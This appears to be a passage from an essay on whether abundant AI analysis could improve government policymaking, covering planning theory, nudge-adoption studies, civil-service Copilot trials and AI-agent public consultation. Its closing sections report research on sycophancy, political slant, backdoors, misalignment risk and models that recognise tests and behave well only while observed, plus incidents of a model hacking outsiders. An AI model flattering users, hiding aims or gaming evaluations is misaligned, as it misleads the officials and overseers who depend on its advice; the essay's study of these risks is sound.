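*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by the Berkeley design professor Horst Rittel and city planner Melvin Webber, explains why such experiments are rare. It contrasts "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, with the "wicked" problems of social policy. A chess player can try a line of moves and start again, but a city can't build a motorway as a trial and then easily undo it, because people will have lost their homes and businesses will have moved. The effects may also continue for generations, so there is no date when the results are complete. Scott's foresters had to wait most of a century to see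 their mistake clearly.

The feedback objection then has this form:

1. Advisers learn which policies work mainly by seeing results.
2. Governments rarely make the same choice twice in the same conditions, and the results take years.
3. If the existing evidence fits two explanations equally well, further thought can't show which is right.
4. Therefore even unlimited computing would leave an adviser uncertain about many policies.

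The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

*new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)*

Suppose that early in an epidemic hospitals report very few sick children. Perhaps children rarely catch the disease, or perhaps they catch it as often as adults but have mild symptoms. If each explanation gives a 90 per cent chance of seeing so few sick children, the reports don't change the odds between the two, even if a million digital workers study them for a year. The answer matters because closing schools would do much more good if the second explanation were true. Testing whole families' blood for antibodies could settle the question, but people need time to develop antibodies and somebody has to collect the samples.

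More analysis can still shorten the wait. An AI system could work out that the family survey was the most useful study to do, design it overnight and search for places that had already closed their schools. It might also notice that the evidence fit one explanation better than the other. The objection is strongest where analysts have already used the existing evidence thoroughly, which governments often haven't done.

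Shulman told Wiblin that some people already do better than others on such questions, which implies that there is some skill for a machine to acquire. The record of superforecasters supports him, although Tetlock's specialists often failed to beat generalists. Shulman's point shows that advisers can do better than average, but not how far a machine could surpass the best people, who may already be near the limit of what the evidence allows.

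Shulman also distinguished accuracy from usefulness. On a disputed question, the most reasonable estimate may be a 70 per cent chance that a policy will work, and further analysis may never bring it closer to certainty. But if one party acts as though the policy were certain to work and another as though it were certain to fail, a trusted estimate of 70 per cent would still improve the decision.

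Shulman acknowledged that such a system would be hard to train. A computer can play millions of games of Go and learn from each one, but "we have only one history". Predictions about what will happen to a million different workers next year provide many nearly separate lessons, but so much of the economy moves together that predictions about the whole provide few. Developers who correct a model for failing to foresee the 2008 recession, for example, also give it a strong hint about unemployment in 2009. Shulman expected very capable AI to beat today's economic forecasters by a wide margin, but to learn far less than it could from billions of planets with different economies.

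To get around the shortage, he proposed testing methods of reasoning instead of individual answers. Scientists know, for example, that studies are more reliable when journals accept them before the results are in. Developers could find out which rules like this make an AI more accurate on questions with known answers, then have it follow the same rules on questions without them. They could also give a model only what people knew in 1900 and see whether it predicted quantum mechanics. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that rules that work on questions with known answers also work on the rest, and nobody can check that assumption.

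The shortage of repeated decisions also makes it hard for governments to tell which advisers are better. Suppose a generalist picks the better of two policies 60 per cent of the time and an expert 70 per cent, and that everyone later agrees which policy was better. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a government would need to see about 180 of the expert's decisions, which would take about 180 years at one decision a year.

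### Aims that emerge from the choice

The planners Rittel and Webber thought that people disagree about what the problem is even before they look for a solution. People may blame street crime on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation implies a different remedy. There is also no objective definition of fairness by which to compare the remedies. Rittel and Webber concluded that people can judge a policy to be better or worse, but it can't be correct in the way that the solution to an equation is.

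Lindblom reached a similar view by watching officials. His essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) compares two ways of making policy, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* shows side by side. In the textbook method, officials first clarify their values and then look for the best means of achieving them. In the method Lindblom thought they actually used, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, and choose values and means together.

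His 1961 paper explains why. Most people can't say how much inflation they would accept to reduce unemployment until they see particular policies that offer different amounts of each. Elections don't settle the matter, since a winning candidate has taken many positions and most budget choices never come up in the campaign. But people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. Two legislators may both vote for a sales tax for different reasons, and a debate about ultimate aims might only divide them.

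The resulting objection is about values:

1. People disagree about aims, and many discover their own priorities only when they face real options.
2. Choosing a policy therefore also settles what the policy is for.
3. Knowledge of what each option would do can't show how much each aim should count.
4. Therefore an adviser who recommends one policy is partly choosing between values, and greater intelligence can't make that choice correct.

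Lindblom also had a practical reason for muddling through: nobody could compare everything. The American federal budget filled 2,000 pages, and the records of committee hearings filled many thousands more. AI weakens this part of his case considerably. A budget with 5,000 items contains about 12.5 million pairs to compare (5,000 × 4,999 ÷ 2), too many for a committee but feasible for a data centre. However, each comparison requires a judgement about how much, say, a mile of road is worth in school meals, and computing power alone doesn't supply that judgement.

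*Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, finds that the evidence for Lindblom's criticism of the textbook method has grown stronger since 1959, on both people's mental limits and conflict over policy. Lindblom's alternative has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, though many fields use parts of it. Abundant AI analysis could ease the mental limits without reducing the conflict.

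Advisers can answer the values objection well by describing the trade-off and letting someone else choose. Suppose that closing schools for four more weeks would prevent 400 deaths but make 8 million pupils each miss four weeks of lessons. That is 32 million pupil-weeks, or 80,000 for each death prevented. The adviser can tell the minister that closure makes sense only if preventing one death is worth more than 80,000 pupil-weeks of schooling. Whether it is worth that much is the right question, though the minister may find it horrible, and the adviser leaves it to the minister to answer.

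Even so, the adviser has influenced the answer by choosing what to count. If those who died would have lived another ten years on average, the same closure means losing 8,000 pupil-weeks per year of life saved, which sounds quite different. Neither figure includes children who are unsafe at home. An essay in *When Values Conflict*, a 1976 collection on policy analysis, argues that analysts have contributed most by clarifying issues and inventing new objectives and alternatives, and that writers on the subject put too much emphasis on finding the best option. If so, analysts' own values matter most in the work where they contribute most.

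An AI adviser could reduce this influence by presenting the choice in several ways, counting deaths in one version and years of life in another. It could also draft twenty workable policies in an hour, and ministers could find out what they cared about by reacting to them. That would help governments get better at what Lindblom called muddling through.

### Agents that speak for the public

The public's values matter as well as ministers', and AI might make it possible to consult people in far more depth than a survey allows. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a series of experiments. Each participant had an AI agent that interviewed them about their views and then argued for those views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI, the policy writer, redrafted the policy as the discussion went on.

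The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing imaginary people had to write rules for large groups of AI agents working together. Some proposals were interesting, such as protection for agents that report misconduct by other agents, but the agents agreed too easily, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a fixed budget between four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another. When the topic was privacy, for example, the priorities included ownership of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

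They then ran 5,947 budget discussions, again with imaginary people, to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to the one the represented person wanted:

*similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets*

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 per cent each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

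Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferred figures. Exaggerating the figures helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent relied on logic or personal stories made no detectable difference. Several of these advantages are unrelated to how many people hold a view or how strongly they hold it. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct their agents, or could pay for a better model, might get more of what they wanted.

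Finally, 746 Americans took part, after the researchers had excluded 68 others who failed an attention check. The sample resembled the American population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Everyone tried three procedures in random order, each on a different topic in AI safety:

| Procedure | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
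| Representation by an agent | Gave an interview, then left the debate to the agent | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

People preferred speaking for themselves to using an agent, and preferred an agent to the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches their detailed questionnaire. On the ten-point scale in the table, agents closed only a little over half of that gap (0.8 ÷ 1.5). Agents closed 82 per cent of the gap in how fair people thought the procedure was, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

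Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

The procedures also changed participants' own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they debated in person and 13.9 points when an agent debated for them. This fits Lindblom's claim that people work out their priorities while choosing. It also suggests that an agent negotiating from a month-old interview may defend a view the person would have dropped.

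The experiment offers encouraging evidence that people would accept such agents, but little evidence about whether the resulting policies would be good. In all three procedures, AI systems playing imaginary people filled the other four places, so no participant had to compromise with a real opponent. Participants also had no school or job at stake. They were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among real people, which none of them had tried. The researchers recommend using agents to supplement human participation, not replace it.

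Agents could tell a government much more about what the public wants, but not how to combine those wishes when they conflict. Somebody would still have to decide whether a parent's agent should count for more than other people's on school closures, and how long each agent may speak.

### Objections to AI and objections to advice

The feedback objection applies to human experts as much as to AI. An epidemiologist in February 2020 had the same thin evidence about children as any machine would have had, and no government has seen her make 180 lockdown decisions. Better data would help both only if they included a real contrast, such as two similar regions that had closed their schools at different times. Where no such contrast exists yet, even the most able adviser has to wait for one.

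The values objection also applies to any adviser, human or AI. A human expert who recommends a lockdown is weighing deaths against schooling, often without saying so. Better data would describe that trade-off more precisely, but the minister would still have to weigh one against the other.

Access to data matters most to the knowledge objection. With hospital records and permission to question staff, an AI system could know more about a provincial outbreak than most officials in the capital do. It would still depend on people's willingness to speak, and it would lack skills that nobody had recorded. Some human experts have an advantage here. A former hospital manager who now advises a minister has practical knowledge that she can't fully explain, and knows which old colleague to ring when the figures look wrong. A ministry that replaced her with a system trained on documents would lose that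 knowledge and those contacts.

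## What limits government when analysis is plentiful

A ministry could meet these objections as far as possible by keeping the former hospital manager, collecting good local data and using as many AI analysts as it wants. Somebody would still have to approve the analysts' recommendations, pay for them and carry them out. If one of those steps is the bottleneck, meaning it limits the speed or quality of the whole process however much the other steps improve, better analysis will change less than its supporters expect.

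### How much time instant analysis would save

Suppose a policy takes 30 months from the first proposal to the first results, and analysis takes 12 of those months, or 40 per cent. If AI made the analysis instant, the other 18 months would remain, so the whole would go only 1.67 times as fast (30 ÷ 18). Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)*

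Here *p* is the share of the time that analysis takes, and *s* is how many times faster the analysis becomes. Making the analysis ten times as fast speeds up this policy 1.56 times, so making it instant would add little more. The share matters far more, since instant analysis would make a policy ten times as fast if analysis took 90 per cent of the time, but only 1.11 times as fast if it took 10 per cent. Planning for school closures in February 2020 was nearly all analysis and drafting, whereas most of the time needed for a new hospital is spent building it.

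The other steps can be very slow. A minister has to find time for the proposal, the public may have a right to comment, lawyers have to check that the plan is legal, and some policies need a new law. Officials have to buy what the policy requires, and nurses, inspectors or benefits staff have to deliver it. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, cites an official estimate that American federal agencies take four years on average to make a rule when they must publish a draft and consider the public's comments. California's unemployment agency had spent eleven years trying to buy a new computer system when Pahlka arrived to help in the summer of 2020.

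Some of this later work is also analysis that AI can do, such as sorting public comments, drafting clauses and comparing bids. If AI also halved the remaining 18 months, the policy would take nine months and go 3.3 times as fast. But AI can't shorten the weeks that citizens need to respond, or make a parliament vote sooner.

Faster analysis can lengthen the queue at the next step. A minister who spends ten hours a week on proposals, at half an hour each, can decide 20 a week. If officials using AI send 60, either 40 must wait or each gets ten minutes. An AI system could rank the proposals, but whoever sets the ranking criteria decides which ones the minister never sees.

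### Whether officials act on evidence

Even if government decides no faster, analysis could still be worth having if it led to better choices. But officials would have to act on it, and researchers have tested whether they do.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a "nudge", such as a simpler letter asking drivers to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from 15 per cent.

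This evidence was unusually easy to use, because it came from each city's own residents, the change cost almost nothing, and the officials responsible had helped to design it. From March 2021, the researchers contacted every department to ask what it was now sending out. They found that the cities had adopted the nudge after only 27 per cent of the trials.

| Trials compared | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
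| City already sent the letter or email / city created it for the trial | 67% / 12% |
| Effect in the top third / in the bottom third | 38% / 17% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there / had left | 33% / 19% |
| Larger cities / smaller cities | 32% / 22% |
| Nudge had a clear positive effect / appeared to do harm | 30% / 25% |

Cities were almost as likely to keep a nudge that seemed to have backfired as one that had clearly worked. They may have been somewhat more likely to keep nudges with larger effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. By far the best predictor was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities that had were 55 percentage points more likely to keep the nudge, while academics and nudge specialists had expected a difference of 11 points.

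DellaVigna and his colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. If a city already sends a bill every month, someone only has to change the wording. If it created a letter for the trial, nobody has the job of sending it again, and in most cases nobody did. Cost does not explain the gap, since it was similar for emails, which are nearly free. Differences between well-run and badly run cities don't explain it either, because it also appeared within the same city. Because the cities stopped using many of the nudges that worked, they achieved about a third of the improvement those nudges could have brought.

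The researchers also asked city employees what would help. Employees who had left a successful nudge unused and a separate group of city officials both rated having decision-makers make the work a priority near the top, above money, staff and training. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. These answers weaken the argument that governments lack analysis, although people are not always right about why they failed to do something.

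The evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, first tested whether local leaders wanted research. They offered 764 officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials could buy the results with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, most changed their estimates of how well such programmes work, but about a quarter did not.

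In a second experiment, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters had successfully encouraged people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited used such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used letters at the same 32 per cent rate, the session persuaded about one in seven of those who would not have (10 ÷ 68).

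Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so every hundred invitations led about four more municipalities to adopt reminder letters. That is a good result for a 45-minute session. It also shows that some leaders lacked information that already existed, and an AI adviser could bring such information to every mayor in the country. But a trusted association of municipalities had organised the session, and Hjort and colleagues do not know whether mayors would have responded as well to another source.

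Brazilian mayors have considerable power over local policy, so a mayor who learned about the letters could order that they be sent. In the American cities, the people with the evidence often needed a superior to take an interest. Both experiments also involved cheap changes that hardly anyone opposes.

### When interests decide

Some people see politics as mainly a contest between interests, in which governments keep bad policies because they benefit somebody. Suppose an import tariff costs each of 60 million people £5 a year, or £300 million in total, and brings 200 firms £1 million each, or £200 million. Each firm will pay lobbyists to defend the tariff, but nobody will campaign against it to save £5. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at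 stake.

A tariff could survive even if every minister knew that it cost the country £100 million a year. A thousand more analysts would confirm the figure without changing the outcome. The firms that benefit from it could also hire AI analysts of their own to find the most persuasive case for keeping it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman mainly replies that leaders want results that keep them in power. An adviser can therefore appeal to their self-interest, as the adviser in his COVID-19 example did by linking slow testing to the president's chances of re-election.

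This works when a good policy produces results before the vote, as vaccines might have done in 2020, but it works badly for preparation. If a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance that one starts during a four-year term is about 4 per cent, so the leader who pays for preparation will probably have left office before anyone needs it. An adviser that honestly tried to maximise the leader's chances of re-election might recommend spending the money on something voters would notice.

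He next replies that abundant AI staff would ease implementation by following an order through every office and identifying which official to replace or which regulation to cancel. The survey of city employees gives this some support. If successful nudges lack priority from above, a mayor with AI staff could check on all of them every month. The mayor would still need the authority to act on what the staff found, as Kate Bingham needed the prime minister's backing at the Vaccine Taskforce.

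Shulman also argues that obstruction works only when voters blame the wrong people. During the Obama administration, for example, Democrats accused Republicans in Congress of creating gridlock and then campaigning against it. He thinks the political effect would be enormous if even 5 per cent of voters used honest AI to work out who was responsible. The arithmetic supports him, because 5 per cent of voters switching from one party to the other would move the gap between them by ten points, more than enough to decide a close election.

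It is less certain that those voters would want such an adviser. Shulman concedes that people prefer news that makes their own side look good, and that abundant AI labour could produce polished propaganda for views that now have few capable defenders. He still expects the truth to gain on balance. Even if he is right, well-informed voters may keep the tariff, because they can know exactly who costs them £5 and still care more about hospitals.

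Analysis might help more by finding a bargain. Shulman mentions that AI could improve deals between businesses or countries. If the government abolished the tariff and collected £4 a year from each person for the firms, everyone would be £1 better off and the firms would receive £240 million instead of £200 million. But the firms would have to believe that later governments would keep paying, and an adviser can't promise that on those governments' behalf.

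### Rules that grow stricter on the way down

Some policies stall even though nobody with power opposes them. Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, blames a "cascade of rigidity". Legislators write a sensible, flexible law. Each layer of government below them turns it into more specific guidance, and officials who fear blame choose the strictest reading.

One American law on information security lists about 300 protective measures, and software teams are meant to choose the relevant ones. But according to Pahlka, agencies routinely make teams implement all 300, which can add months or years. Several layers of managers must approve the software, and most of them can't judge which measures matter. A manager who accepts fewer than 300 could be blamed for a later breach, but nobody gets into trouble for requiring them all. The team then spends time on the checklist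 that it could have spent testing the software's security.

Hiring works in a similar way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer saw no connection between the programming tools on his CV and the wording of the job description, and rejected him. When the team objected, the personnel office advised him to sell computers in a shop for a few years and try again. The hiring rules were meant to prevent favouritism, but he got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened for him.

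AI could overcome much of this. It could write the evidence for 300 security measures in days, and it would have recognised the tools on Cable's CV. It could also trace each requirement to the law that supposedly imposes it. Pahlka reports that many officials believe it is illegal to let nurses assess nurses for a job, or data scientists assess data scientists, although the law permits it. Such a search would be very useful to a government that wanted to remove needless rules.

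Approvals are harder to speed up. Suppose six managers must all agree, and each approves 90 per cent of sensible plans. If they decide independently, only 53 per cent of those plans will get all six approvals (0.9⁶). Better briefing from AI might halve each manager's chance of refusing, which would raise the figure to 74 per cent (0.95⁶). Removing three of the managers would raise it to 73 per cent without AI (0.9³).

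AI could also create more paperwork for government. A team can object to a new form that takes two weeks to fill in, but the objection sounds weaker if AI can fill in the form within minutes, so managers may ask for more forms. Campaigners and companies can use AI to send longer comments on every draft rule, and agencies have to consider them.

Governments also make rules specifically for AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, called for public consultation, studies of unequal effects, a way to appeal and a right to opt out. Pahlka thought each safeguard reasonable on paper, but pointed out that the postal service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Read literally, the order seemed to require the service to let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes. In another case, an official told health researchers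 that certain programmes could not use "algorithms". This would have ruled out basic statistics, but somebody later corrected the mistake.

Pahlka chose the cases she uses as evidence, so they can't show how often the cascade happens or how much harm the same rules prevent. She accepts that government needs constraints on AI. She proposes asking agencies which obstacles to remove and giving them more people who can build and run systems, whereas Congress has usually responded to failure with more orders. On her account, AI would make the paperwork easier, but someone with authority would still have to reduce the number of people who can say no.

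### What AI has done in government offices so far

The largest British trial gave 20,000 officials in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure comes from a survey in which about 7,100 users chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The average uses the midpoint of each range and counts the top one as 60 minutes.

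If all 20,000 officials saved 26 minutes a day, their departments gained the equivalent of about 1,150 full-time staff. But the trial measured how people used the software and how they felt about it, not how many cases or documents they finished. The time saved was also spread across many people. Seventeen officials together save about one working day, but no manager can assign that day to a new project.

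The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) is newer and better designed. It compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 colleagues without the tool. After adjusting for their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the survey missed. Both groups also estimated their own time. The reported savings on single tasks were larger, at 26 minutes for searching and 25 for emails, so the 19 minutes can't be their sum unless other tasks took longer.

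Pennsylvania reported a much larger saving from its pilot, which gave ChatGPT to 175 employees of 14 state agencies. In exit surveys, they said they saved 95 minutes a day by using it for about 35 minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’ as he unveils pilot program* (2025). If both figures are right, they did 130 minutes of work in 35. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that the participants were volunteers who did not represent the state's workforce, and that 136 of them gave feedback. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports savings of 30 to more than 60 minutes.

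| Trial | Reported saving per day | Compared with non-users? |
|---|---|---|
| British departments, Copilot | 26 minutes | No |
| Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot | 19 minutes | Yes, but not at random |
| Pennsylvania, ChatGPT | 95 minutes | No |
| North Carolina Treasurer, ChatGPT | 30 to 60+ minutes | No |

Another British department, the Department for Business and Trade, examined such estimates more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Users kept a diary of each task, and analysts subtracted the time spent on output that was never used and on tasks people did only because they had the tool. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6. For generating images, a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours.

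The department also watched six users and five non-users do the same tasks. Users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for non-users, and their summaries were more accurate. But they took longer over data analysis and did it worse, even though the diaries had recorded a time saving. They finished presentations faster but made more errors in them. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this, but the results suggest that users can be mistaken even about whether the tool is helping.

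The department did not find robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without the tool had noticed no improvement. Some users moved to more important work, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime. According to the Australian Government's *Evaluation findings*, about 40 per cent of participants in a similar trial could move time to more valuable work, and checking the tool's output used up some of the time saved.

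Policy staff gained less than most. Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that disagreed, and the business department's legal and policy staff found it of little use beyond simple tasks. These are the jobs where AI would most need to help if it is to substitute for scarce expertise. But the trials tested an office assistant from 2024, and systems that can work for hours without help might do much better. Experiments outside government, which measured finished work, already showed better results than the diaries. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) cites one in which professionals using ChatGPT wrote reports and emails in 40 per cent less time, with quality 18 per cent higher.

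The clearest evidence of completed work in government comes from Consult, the British tool that sorts replies to public consultations. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry by theme in about two hours, for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers in the earlier Scottish consultation took a median of 23 seconds to check each response. At that speed, the experts could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, so they probably checked a sample of about 7 per cent.

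The government also reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones, is a fairer measure. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. Consult therefore did this job at least as well as people, though by a smaller margin than the percentages suggest.

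Ministers hope the tool will save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million, across some 500 consultations, or about 150 days for each. The government credits Consult with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. But sorting the responses was only one step in that decision, and abolishing the regulator also required new legislation.

### Why governments adopt AI slowly

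Governments can adopt some AI quickly. In the first month of the British trial, 83 per cent of licence holders used Copilot. In February 2026, Massachusetts announced that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Staff could add these tools to what they already did, much like the American nudges that went into existing letters. The British government also had its own assistant, Redbox, which 5,330 officials used at its peak. It stopped developing Redbox partly because Microsoft and others now offered similar tools within existing software deals.

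Redesigning a service around AI is much slower. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the American federal government is falling behind private companies, and recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and modernising data systems. Each of these is harder for an agency than for most firms. A firm can buy a product and cancel it a month later, while an agency has to run a competition that losing bidders may challenge. Pahlka adds that agencies have outsourced so much that many don't know what they would use AI for. They ask their suppliers, who usually recommend another contract.

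Getting the necessary data can be just as difficult. Privacy laws restrict how agencies combine records, often for good reasons. When 25 federal agencies had to assess whether they treated different groups fairly, 21 reported serious problems with the data they needed. An AI system meant to detect unfair treatment in benefits would run into the same problems.

A benefits agency also has less incentive than a firm to adopt useful technology, because its claimants can't leave for a rival. Officials who introduce a system that fails may face an inquiry, but they rarely lose their careers over delay. Some caution is justified, since a wrongful accusation of fraud can ruin a family and so does far more harm than a shop's bad recommendation. Officials must also be able to explain and defend the decisions they make with AI.

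Forethought warns that a government that adopts AI slowly for years might then rush it in after a crisis, with little time for testing. It suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts that agencies could borrow. Such a team could supply the technical skill an agency lacked, but it would also need someone who knew how the agency worked. In 2020, a colleague told Pahlka that a few of the 5,000 employees at California's unemployment agency understood individual parts of its computer systems, but nobody understood how they all fitted together.

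## Trust, responsibility and power when machines advise

A government that overcame these delays would still need good grounds for accepting the argument's last premise, that relying on AI would be safe and legitimate. That premise could be false even if the advice were excellent, because a minister may be unable to tell that it is, and there may be nobody accountable for the result when it is not.

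### Choosing an adviser without being an expert

A minister who can't tell which of five epidemiologists to believe will have the same trouble with five AI systems. A record of accurate forecasts helps, and the best systems now have one, but predicting petrol prices well is weak evidence that a system will give good advice on regulating the AI industry. If ChatGPT recommended a rule that suited OpenAI, as in Shulman's example, a sensible regulator would want a second opinion. The systems best able to give one come from OpenAI's competitors, which may want the same rule.

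Companies' own accounts of their products already cause this problem. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which its AI model, Claude, hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked it back, and Amodei, the company's head, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. People are responsible for the letter, so it is not evidence about Claude's advice, but it shows why a legislator might want to hear from someone outside the company.

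Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people each political faction trusts should help to build or audit the systems. American conservatives might accept an unwelcome fact from Grok, which Elon Musk's company makes, but reject it from ChatGPT. He also suggested that each party could train its own model purely to predict events, then examine the model's internal workings to see what it represents as true. If the models agreed, voters who didn't understand the technology could trust the answer, just as they trust geology because scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived.

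If rival political parties each had their own AI model and the models agreed, that would be good evidence that neither party had rigged its model, which is probably what partisans fear most. It would be weaker evidence that the answer was right, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes and the parties' models would learn from much the same text.

Shulman thought the hardest case was a government whose own AI is behind. Such a government can't fully check a stronger foreign system, and its owner won't hand over the software for inspection. He proposed having a weaker but trusted model question the stronger one, since following a proof is easier than finding one. This should work well for a claim with checkable steps, such as a calculation of what a tax cut would cost. It would work less well for a recommendation that leaves out an important risk, because the weaker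 model would have to identify the risk itself.

Nobody can yet rule out a backdoor in an AI system, a hidden tendency to behave differently when it receives a special signal. Russian and Chinese agencies can search Windows for security flaws but can't expect to find them all, and a neural network is harder to inspect than ordinary software.

### Flattery, slant and deception

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues responded to models' answers by expressing doubt and asking whether the models were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. That model is now obsolete, but in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 newer models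 endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants also trusted the flattering answers more, so customer demand may not lead developers to fix the problem.

Ministers already have staff who flatter them. But the same AI adviser could flatter a minister, the minister's officials and the Treasury on the same day, and each would take the others' agreement as confirmation.

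Political slant is harder to measure, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Asking the models for neutral answers reduced the slant people saw. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues asked about 300 people to divide a city's budget as if they were the mayor. Those who discussed the budget with a model the researchers had slanted moved towards its position, even when it contradicted their own party's.

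A government might also be tempted to choose the most persuasive adviser. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults and found that the methods that made models more persuasive generally made their claims less accurate.

The most worrying possibility is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps while appearing helpful. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout its models' behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company nevertheless raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

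In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, the organisation that times AI on software tasks, examined that argument. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

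This conclusion is less reassuring for a ministry than it sounds, because an adviser could mislead a government badly for years without causing a catastrophe. The reason for the low rating would also disappear as models improved, which is when governments would most want to use them.

Testing is difficult because a model may notice the test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic's report acknowledges that this may happen more often than the company believes. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden fault, and a test catches 80 per cent of faulty models and passes every sound one. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being faulty (0.01 ÷ 0.96). If faulty models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them, the chance is about 4 per cent (0.04 ÷ 0.99), close to the 5 per cent chance before the test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*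 (Cotra, 2026) states that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests.

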